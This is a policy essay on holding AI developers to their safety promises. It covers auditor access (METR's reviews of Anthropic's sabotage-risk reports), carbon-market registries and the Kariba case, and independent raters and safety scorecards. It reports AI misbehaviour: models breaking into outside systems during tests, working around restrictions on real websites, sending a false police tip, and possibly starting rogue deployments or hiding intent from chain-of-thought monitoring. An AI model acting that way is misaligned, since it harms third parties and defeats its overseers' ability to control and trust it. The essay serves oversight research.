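The four types of information in the second row differ in how directly they show what people did. Suppose a framework requires a safety officer to approve every release. An organisation chart, which is structural information, shows that the officer exists. Her approval email, which is procedural, shows that she approved a particular release. Operational information, such as the engineers' messages, might reveal that they went ahead before she replied. The system log, which is technical, gives the exact time of the release. A reviewer who saw only the chart and the email would conclude that the company had complied,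 even if the release came before the approval.

A minimalist review is worth very little to outsiders. An accounting firm with almost no knowledge of frontier AI could conduct one by reading charts and board minutes, and the company could then announce the review without publishing its result or changing any plans. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such an announcement gives outsiders only minimal assurance. They offer the approach partly because wider access costs more and creates security risks. The review may still help the company's directors, who often know less than its engineers.

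The more ambitious review pairs an accounting firm with an AI evaluation firm because they have different weaknesses. Accounting firms know how to review compliance and handle confidential information but have little experience with frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review by the time the paper appeared in 2025.

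Wider access also cannot make employees talk. They may fear retaliation, expect a successful launch to raise the value of their shares, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. If they know that a reviewer will read their messages, they may move sensitive discussions somewhere that leaves no record. Homewood's team suggests private interviews and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These would help most with mistakes such as those involving models B and C, which many engineers might know about and have no personal reason to hide.

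### What METR and Apollo Research have seen

METR has published unusually detailed accounts of its access. In August 2025 Anthropic gave it a draft report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team had about ten weeks for the review. The team saw the unredacted draft, an internal critique of it, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a past decision about Opus 4's capabilities.

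The team also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. If a developer penalises a model in training for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, which would make its written reasoning poor evidence of what it intends. Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

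A follow-up question uncovered this mistake, but Anthropic did the checking itself. The reviewers could not directly verify its estimates of how much more computing had gone into the new models. They also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to test whether the accounts matched, but spoke to only one. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could review the text before publication, and it asked for no changes. METR agreed that the risk was low. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, count the review among the first AAL-1 audits.

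METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI as a research partner. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The study examined how training affects a model's behaviour, not whether OpenAI had kept a promise, but auditors would need similar access to learn what a model can do when its safeguards fail.

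Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took much less time. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February 2026, and the review was ready for its approval three weeks later. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, and the reviewers wrote that they would have been less confident in their conclusion without that record of use. They saw the five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic also told them privately that one experiment on the model's ability to sabotage work unnoticed was flawed and had probably overstated that ability. This made them slightly less worried about the ability but slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments.

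One of METR's sharpest criticisms needed no special access. Anthropic argued that the model could not replace a junior researcher, mainly because none of 16 employees in a survey thought it could soon do so. Another document that Anthropic had already published showed that five of them had originally called this likely or already possible, then changed their answers after the company followed up. The reviewers thought the follow-up might have pressured the employees, but still agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

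This time Anthropic could block publication altogether, but it let the reviewers say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none appeared. Anthropic didn't block the review, and the reviewers reworded one minor point to protect confidential information. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact sensitive details but not block publication. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined another Anthropic report and drew on the same private answers and redacted passages, so an evaluator that keeps working with a company can reuse what it has already learned.

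Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment covering 16 February to 16 March, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. This reduces the danger of portfolio blindness because the evaluators examined models that the public may never see. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so evaluators may learn less from chains of thought in future.

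The four companies had no right to approve the joint report, but they could remove private information about themselves. They could also withdraw without an announcement until they had approved some of that information for inclusion, so readers can't tell whether another company began the process and dropped out. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

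METR's access to Anthropic is the deepest an auditor has had so far. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers could use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing, headcount and AI use. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

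Private access also let the evaluators compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it hid how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

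The months of work and the staff interviews resemble an AAL-2 audit, but the assessment focused on the pace of research rather than the company's safety practices in general. The public saw much less than the evaluators did. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, while the evaluators could disclose that it had made redactions and whether their findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

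### Trade secrets and security

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up to work on safety, makes the companies' case for limiting access in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights in particular. It also recommends that assessors prove they can keep secrets before they receive any. The Forum argues that detailed descriptions of safeguards could help criminals get round them, and that repeating a company's tests exactly may be impossible if they depend on secret techniques or on systems the company cannot share securely. It sees outside assessors as an addition to, not a replacement for, a company's own safety teams, which know its systems better.

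These companies have an interest in keeping access narrow because they would be audited, but the security risk is real. An auditor that works for several developers holds secrets from all of them and might leak one company's methods to another, even by accident. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count includes third parties other than auditors, and we can't use it to estimate how likely an auditor is to cause a leak without knowing how many companies and contractors were involved. But stolen model weights could do far more damage than most stolen business records.

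Other industries share secrets with outsiders under strict conditions. When two companies plan a merger, a "clean team" may examine confidential data in an isolated system while staying out of decisions in which it could misuse what it learns. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. Auditors could work in the company's offices or on monitored computers, and different auditors could examine different parts of the business so that none sees everything. Some material could stay hidden even from the auditor, who would run tests on it inside a secure computing environment. This can also keep the auditor's test questions secret from the company. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

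Such measures answer most of the objections to letting an auditor see internal records. For example, an AAL-2 auditor checking the promise about testing before internal use would need test dates, usage logs and interviews, but not a copy of the weights. These measures work less well at AAL-3, where the auditor needs access to the full inner workings of every model and the Forum's concerns are stronger.

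Secrecy is a better reason to keep evidence from the public than from an auditor. Anthropic told METR that it made its November redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason may be sincere, since a company worried about the pace of AI would not want to speed up its rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more.

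An auditor who has read the passages cut from a report can at least say whether they matter. In its sabotage reviews, METR assessed whether the company had given accurate reasons for each cut, whether the cuts fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any disagreement. In March 2026, METR found all five cuts reasonable but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. In November, METR went further and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

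Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already allow. They also recommend that an independent body settle disputes. If a developer would not show when it had tested a model, for example, the auditor would treat the refusal as a reason to doubt that the test came first, and would say so in its published findings.

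## Public registries of promises and results

Auditors' findings are easy to lose track of, so anyone judging how well a company has kept its word over several years needs its old promises, deadlines and results in one place, where the company can't edit them. In the United States, the voluntary carbon market has had private registries since the 1990s. They reliably record who owns each credit, but have been much less reliable about whether the credit represents a real climate benefit.

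### What a carbon registry does

Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* (2025) requires anyone who wants to list a project, or to issue, trade or retire credits, to open an account first. Before a project earns any credits, its developer submits a description of it and a map of its boundaries. Verra posts these documents, leaving out commercially sensitive information, and takes public comments for 30 days. Transparency International U.S.'s *Offsetting Accountability in the Voluntary Carbon Market* (2025) recommends going further and publishing everything that developers submit to their auditors.

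A credit's serial number stops its owner from selling it twice. At the Climate Action Reserve, another American registry, the number identifies the registry and the project and stays the same through every sale. But serial numbers can't stop a developer from earning credits for the same tonnes under two programmes, so Verra also asks for evidence that the developer has cancelled any credits from the other one. A third kind of double counting is harder to prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Carbon Offsets* (2026) gives the example of an American company that buys credits from a wind farm abroad. If the company and the wind farm's host country both count the reduction towards their climate targets, the same tonne is counted twice even though the registry's records are correct.

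A forest can burn down after its developer has sold the credits, so registries also require each forest project to put some of its credits into a shared reserve, called a buffer. Riskier projects must put in more. Suppose a project stores 100,000 tonnes, puts 12,000 credits into the buffer and sells the other 88,000. If a fire then releases 30,000 tonnes, Verra cancels 30,000 buffer credits, of which 18,000 came from other projects. In December 2025 Verra began testing two alternatives, an insurance policy and a fund that the developer fills from its sales.

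The buffer's credits come from the same projects as the credits it protects, so where developers have inflated their baselines, they have inflated the buffer too, and contributing more credits would not fix this.

### How the registry earns its money

Verra keeps the registry, but it also approves the methodologies and auditors and decides how many credits each project gets. In 2023 it earned $23 million in fees for issuing credits, nearly 80 per cent of its revenue, according to Transparency International U.S.

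Under the 2020 fee schedule, Verra earned less whenever it reduced a claim. Halving a claim of a million credits, for example, cost it $70,000 in fees. Battocletti and colleagues contrast this with credit rating agencies, which are also paid by the companies whose bonds they rate, but whose fees don't depend on the rating.

Since January 2025, Verra has charged developers 23 cents for every tonne they claim, however many tonnes it approves. It said it changed the formula to encourage developers to submit accurate claims. A developer that claims 100,000 tonnes and receives 50,000 credits still pays $23,000.

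This removes the penalty for reducing a claim, which is an improvement. But under the current fee schedule, which Verra (2026) published in July, developers owe the levy only when they request their credits, so Verra collects no levy on a claim it rejects outright. Verra also still earns more when developers claim more.

Conflicts of interest at the carbon registry Verra matter most when it writes the rules for issuing credits. Transparency International U.S. cites a study in which the same forest project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one methodology as under another. Developers can choose between registries, so a registry that tightens its rules may lose them to a competitor. Some developers have also helped write the rules. C-Quest Capital helped develop the cookstove methodology that its own projects used, and Verra approved it while C-Quest's chief executive sat on Verra's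 board. Verra has since taken over most methodology development.

### Kariba

The Kariba project, which began in 2011, was supposed to protect forest in Zimbabwe. Carbon Green Investments (CGI) owned it, and South Pole, a carbon trading firm, wrote the baseline and sold about €100 million worth of credits. South Pole first estimated that the project would generate 52 million credits over its lifetime. After it applied one of Verra's approved methodologies, VM0009, the estimate rose to nearly 200 million.

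VM0009 did include a way to correct a bad forecast. The developer predicted how much forest a similar area nearby would lose, then periodically compared the prediction with the actual loss. If the prediction was too high, Verra in effect treated the excess credits as an advance, issuing the developer fewer in later years until the excess was made up.

The correction depended on the project staying in the programme. REDD-Monitor's *15.2 million fake carbon credits were sold from the Kariba REDD project* reports that journalists, starting with the Dutch outlet Follow the Money in January 2023, showed Kariba had far too many credits. Verra suspended the project that October, after an article in the *New Yorker*. In 2024, while Verra was still investigating, CGI withdrew the project from the registry, which the rules allowed.

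Verra finished reviewing the carbon accounting in September 2025. It found that the comparison area had lost much less forest than predicted, and that 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits it had issued were excess.

| Kariba's credits | Number | What Verra did |
|---|---|---|
| Excess, already retired by buyers | 10,321,531 | Asked CGI to buy and cancel replacements; left the originals valid |
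| Excess, still in buyers' or traders' accounts | 4,898,989 | Invited the holders to cancel them; asked CGI to replace the rest |
| Issued, and supported by the review | 11,602,433 | Left them in place |
| Approved but not yet issued | 10,083,263 | Removed them permanently |
| Kariba's share of the buffer | 5,049,473 | Cancelled them |

Verra could remove about 15 million unused credits on its own authority, but it could only send CGI a request about the 10.3 million that companies had already counted against their emissions.

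Verra calculated that Kariba received 2.3 times the credits it had earned, far below the thirtyfold upper estimate that Giles and Coglianese cited. South Pole had estimated an excess of 27 million credits, and REDD-Monitor complains that Verra hasn't explained why its figure differs.

CGI, which had kept the proceeds from the credits, disputed the bill. It argued, with some justification, that Verra had issued the credits after five separate audits. It also asked to see the data behind the review and wanted the compensation process frozen in the meantime.

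In *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, written for CarbonPlan, a non-profit that studies carbon markets, Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) assessed Verra's options for replacing the retired credits. Buying the cheapest forest credits available would cost about $37 million, and Verra had less than $24 million in net assets. Taking replacements from Verra's buffer, a reserve built for fires and droughts, would use up 14 per cent of it. So Verra was relying on the goodwill of a company that Joel Finkelstein, in a statement for Verra about the planned withdrawal, had called a "self-professed bad actor".

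Badgley and colleagues see a general flaw here. A developer that learns it has received too many credits can stay and make up the excess, paying for staff and audits with little to sell, or it can leave. Leaving becomes more attractive the more credits it has already sold.

Verra had more success with C-Quest. It found that C-Quest's cookstove projects had received 5,004,915 excess credits, and C-Quest had the same number cancelled. Verra had put the projects on hold, but they were still on its registry, so C-Quest had something to lose by refusing.

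The last part of the Kariba review concerned trophy hunting, the handling of money and payments to local communities. In June 2026 Verra announced that the project's auditors had found no evidence of a breach, but they could only reread their old files because CGI's withdrawal had prevented them from gathering new evidence. Verra did not mention any compensation from CGI. The one clear success was that South Pole had asked Verra to cancel the 2.5 million credits it still held. South Pole's *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba* (2026) told past buyers that the status of their retired credits should give them confidence. Those credits are still valid on the registry, including 10.3 million that Verra counts as excess.

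### What an AI registry would record

An AI registry would track promises instead of tonnes. It could give each promise a number that stays the same through every rewrite, much as a carbon credit keeps its number through every sale. Anthropic's original promise about the timing of its safety tests has enough public history to fill in most of an entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact promise | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities every three months |
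| Versions | In force from September 2023; changed to every six months in October 2024 |
| Due date | Three months after the previous round |
| Evidence | Dated test records, held by Anthropic |
| Finding | One round finished three days late, by Anthropic's own account |
| Company's explanation | The delay posed minimal risk, and rushed tests are worse |
| Incidents | Any harm that someone later traces to the late tests |

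The entry is deliberately plain, so a reader could see in half a minute that Anthropic missed a deadline, that the miss was small, that no outsider confirmed it, and that the company then relaxed the rule. Today the same reader would have to find two versions of a long policy and compare them.

Kariba suggests two rules for such a registry. A company should not be able to remove its entries by withdrawing a promise or leaving the scheme. The registry should charge every company a flat fee, or take no money from companies, so that it earns nothing extra by listing more promises or marking more of them as kept.

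### Who keeps records now

Several organisations already do part of this work. METR, for example, maintains an index of published safety frameworks and lists the Seoul signatories that have none. It warns that inclusion is not an endorsement, and the index does not record whether companies have followed their frameworks. If METR started recording broken promises, it would be reporting on companies whose permission it needs to test their models.

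AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run by researchers at Georgetown University, has an entry for the Seoul commitments. The entry is based on a copy of the text from September 2024, with a note that gives this date and refers readers to the official source for anything newer. The note is useful because more organisations joined in February 2025, according to the British government's page on the commitments. The page's update log records the new signatories but not whether the earlier ones had done what they promised.

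The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a tracker with a report card for each Seoul signatory. The tracker comes closest to following the promises themselves, but it relies on what the companies have published.

None of these is a registry like those in carbon markets. The companies don't have to file anything, no auditor's findings go into them, and each is a side project of an organisation that could stop updating it.

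### Late, missing and thin

In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. When TechCrunch asked about the gap, Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, April 2025). The public could use the model in the meantime, so whether the report was late depends on what counts as a release.

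In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch, for *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (April 2025), that the model did not need one because it was "not a frontier model". That was a reasonable use of the term in 2025, but the 2023 pledge covered any model more powerful than the best ones available when the companies signed it, and GPT-4.1 was better than the GPT-4 of 2023. OpenAI could still argue that the release was not "significant". A registry entry with the pledge's original wording would at least have shown that the 2025 meaning of "frontier" was the wrong test.

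The Seoul frameworks had a firm deadline, the French summit in February 2025. Wildeford observed from Paris that several companies met it that week. One of them, xAI, met it only in form, with an eight-page draft that applied to unspecified future models and promised a revised version within three months. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (TechCrunch, May 2025) reported that the three-month deadline had passed without the company acknowledging it. xAI published the finished framework in August. A tracker with a single column for "published a framework" would have shown xAI as compliant throughout.

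METR's index lists no reasons why some signatories never published a framework. A company may have stopped building frontier models, may still be working on a framework, or may have decided to ignore the promise. A registry's maintainers could ask each company which of these applies and publish the answer, or note that the company didn't respond.

### Rewritten promises

Rewritten promises are harder to judge than late ones, because a company that changes a promise before it is due never breaks it. Anthropic ended its unconditional promise to limit the risk from its own models in this way in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

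A reader can find that argument persuasive and still want the change on record. The accurate entry is "withdrawn" rather than "kept" or "broken", because Anthropic dropped the commitment but explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. The entry should also give the date, the old wording and the company's reason.

A company that relaxes a rule a week before launching a model that would have failed it deserves more suspicion than one that does so a year before the rule would have constrained any model. The earlier change may reflect something the company learned. A registry could fix which version of a company's policy governs each model, for instance the one in force when training began. The company could still change its policy at any time, but outsiders would judge the model by the version in force at the start of training.

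### Incidents

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their models took unauthorised actions in the real world. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and Google confirmed others in September.

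Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

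In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little time. The police were angry that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

A company can fail to "detect and report" an incident in two ways. It may take eight weeks to notice what its model did, which shows poor monitoring, or it may notice on the first day and keep quiet for eight weeks, which shows a lack of candour. An incident entry therefore needs the dates when the event happened, when the company found out, and when it told the people affected.

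Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Task Force had told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, and that case prompted the directive. Companies' reports to the task force would become a public record only if someone published them.

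Published incident counts can mislead because some companies search for incidents more thoroughly than others. Anthropic has disclosed many incidents, which could mean that its models behave worst or that it searched harder than its competitors. A company that never reads its test logs will have no incidents from them to report. To make the counts comparable, each company would also have to state how much activity it had reviewed, and an auditor would have to check that figure.

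### Accurate records of false claims

All 26.8 million of Kariba's carbon credits had proper serial numbers, and the registry correctly recorded who owned and retired them, but more than half represented no emissions reduction. An AI registry could fail in the same way. It might record that a company tested one model before its staff used it, with a date and a document attached, even though the company had left another model off the list.

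Clear labels would reduce the danger. Entries marked "the company states", entries marked "an auditor confirmed, after seeing the test logs", and entries that someone disputes should all look different. Verra's "valid" label doesn't make this distinction, and a buyer could easily read it as a judgement about the forest.

A public file can still help others discover that a claim is false. West and colleagues could check forecast credits only for forest projects with enough public data. An AI company could similarly file its test methods and results along with its conclusions, so that sceptical researchers have evidence to examine even without an audit.

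## Independent raters who score from outside

An independent rater takes no part in certification, so it needs no contract with the party it grades, and that party can't dismiss it for a harsh rating. But it also has no right to see private information.

### Why audited credits needed a second opinion

Every credit on Verra's registry has passed an audit, but some represent close to a full tonne of CO2 equivalent and others almost nothing. Suppose two projects sell credits at $5 each, and 90 per cent of the first project's credits are real but only 10 per cent of the second's. A buyer pays about $5.56 per real tonne from the first project and $50 from the second. The registry lists both projects' credits as valid, so a careful buyer has a reason to pay someone who can tell them apart.

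Rating agencies grade carbon credits after the registry has issued them. *Embracing imperfection* (Cabiyo and Field, 2025) reports that these agencies have found deep flaws in many types of project that auditors had approved.

*Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies* (Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego, 2023) examines Sylvera, BeZero, Calyx Global and Renoster. These agencies read the documents that projects must publish and add other evidence, such as satellite data, new research and changes in local law. They then judge additionality, the baseline, leakage and the risk that stored carbon will escape. Unlike an auditor, a rater can conclude that the methodology produced the wrong result.

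A grade is an opinion about how likely a carbon credit is to be real. BeZero and Sylvera use eight grades from AAA to D, where AAA means the highest likelihood that a credit avoids or removes a tonne and BBB means a moderate likelihood. Calyx Global grades the risk that a credit falls short, from A for the lowest risk to E for the highest. Renoster instead estimates what share of a project's credits are genuine. A buyer can use that number to work out how many credits to buy, for instance 2.5 credits rated 0.4 to cover one tonne, but can't do the same with a grade that means "moderate likelihood".

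The agencies earn their money by selling subscriptions, mainly to credit traders, online marketplaces and corporate sustainability departments. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found no evident conflict of interest at any of the four. Sylvera, for example, doesn't sell credits or accept payment from developers, registries or auditors. A rater therefore doesn't lose a developer's business by giving its project a low grade. But a trader who already owns the project's credits would prefer a good grade, so some commercial pressure remains.

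Subscriptions also keep information from the public. In mid-2023 BeZero published all its grades with a short justification for each, while Sylvera and Calyx Global made only some of theirs public and kept the reasoning for customers.

### Different grades for the same forest

Wawrzynowicz and colleagues compared public grades for six projects on 2 June 2023. The raters differed widely on some of them:

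| Project | Sylvera | BeZero | Calyx Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, in the Amazon | Tier 1, the highest of three | C, seventh of eight | D, fourth of five |
| Keo Seima, in Cambodia | Tier 1, under re-evaluation | A, third of eight | E, the lowest of five |
| Mai Ndombe, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Tier 2, under re-evaluation | B, sixth of eight | E, the lowest of five |

Some of the confusion comes from the raters' different scales. Carbon Market Watch's *Rating the Raters* (2023), a briefing by the watchdog group that commissioned the comparison, notes that a B is above average at Calyx Global but below average at Sylvera and BeZero. Different scales can't explain why Keo Seima got one of BeZero's best grades and Calyx Global's worst.

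The agencies also combine their judgements differently. Calyx Global and Renoster don't let the overall grade exceed the additionality score. BeZero could still give a BB, the fifth of its eight grades, to a project with the lowest additionality score, though most such projects received a B or C. Renoster left leakage out of its score. Calyx Global (2026) explains that agencies sort risks into different categories before scoring them, which can change the final grade.

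Six projects are too few to show how often raters disagree. The public grades were also less detailed than the originals, because the marketplace that displayed them had merged Sylvera's eight grades into three and Calyx Global's ten into five. Sylvera responded that it was "only three years into our journey", according to Trellis's article *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims*.

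Better evidence comes from ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, who compared the ratings of prominent agencies in pairs and found correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Differences in measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence. Carbon raters face a similar difficulty because each has to estimate a baseline that nobody can observe.

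### Do grades move prices?

A rater can't cancel a carbon credit, but it could reduce the income of the project's developer if buyers paid less for badly rated credits. In July 2023 BeZero Carbon told the American commodity futures regulator that price and quality had historically been poorly correlated. Its later study, *Towards efficiency*, matched its grades to trades of more than 50 million credits between April 2022 and December 2023. On average, prices rose by 26 per cent with each step up in grade. An A is three steps above a B, so if a B-rated credit cost $4, an A-rated one would cost about $8.

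The price gap between high- and low-integrity credits may have widened since. MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon-Credit Market* (2025) reports that its price index for high-integrity credits was more than four times its low-integrity index in 2025, up from twice in 2024. In May 2025, S&P Global reported estimates that tree-planting credits cost about $5 more per rating band and forest-protection credits about $2 more.

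BeZero and MSCI both sell ratings, so they benefit if people believe grades matter. Their figures also don't establish that the grades caused the price differences, because well-informed buyers might pay more for a good project without looking at its grade. A stronger test would compare the price of the same credits just before and after a rater changed their grade.

Kim, Li and Wu (2026), who don't sell ratings, found that companies whose climate claims attract little outside scrutiny use more cheap, low-quality carbon credits. This suggests that a bad grade won't deter every buyer. If the grade lowers a credit's price, it may drive away careful buyers but make the credit more attractive to careless ones.

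In one study, after an ESG rater downgraded companies, those that would have found it expensive to cut their own emissions used more carbon credits instead. The downgrade changed their behaviour, but it pushed them towards a cheap response. An AI company with a low safety score has a similar option, because publishing another policy document costs much less than delaying a model.

### Scoring the White House pledges

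*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to score AI companies on their promises. The researchers assessed all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments of 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company restricts its model weights to staff who need them.

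They then looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, so the wording of the pledges evidently left a lot to judgement.

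OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make no such models |
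| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they share non-public information with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the list |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
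| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

(The paper also prints an average of 23 per cent for model weights. That figure gives Palantir full marks, while the text counts it among the eleven companies with zero.)

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten. The comparisons largely overlap because all six members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, similar to the later signatories. With so few companies, we can't separate the effect of signing early from that of joining the Forum.

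Perhaps neither had any effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fit the pledges. The researchers had no baseline scores from before 2023, so they couldn't tell what the companies would have done without signing.

### A score for what companies disclose

A score of zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires companies to publish how they behave.

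A developer that keeps its weights under strict control but says nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves, would score zero on all three security indicators, while one that describes excellent controls on its website would score 100 per cent even if its engineers routinely ignored them. The average of 17 per cent is therefore evidence that companies disclose little about their security, but much weaker evidence that their security is bad.

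Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit but reply that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably reveal more without endangering themselves. That is a fair point about basic facts, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, but it applies less to how the programme works.

The scorers rejected some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers counted only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. But they gave credit for a good step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

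### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collect the evidence, and seven outside experts in AI research and governance give the grades.

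The evidence is broader than what Wang's team used. It includes news reports, lawsuits, results on public safety tests, and answers to a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had also taken part in the previous round.

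The survey can reveal facts that no public document contains. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind supplied some details of their arrangements. OpenAI was also the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to its own use of a model. It said the tests were complete only "after some period of broad internal use".

Each expert grades the areas they know and decides how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages them within each area, and then averages the six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, which is a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, and Meta (1.32) got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or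 exceeds human abilities, and none got more than a D+ in that area.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Alibaba Cloud passed with 0.87 and xAI failed with 0.65, because the pass mark is 0.7. The institute also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed or one harsh grader lowered a company's score.

Some of the indicators don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, so a company that doesn't answer loses marks. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

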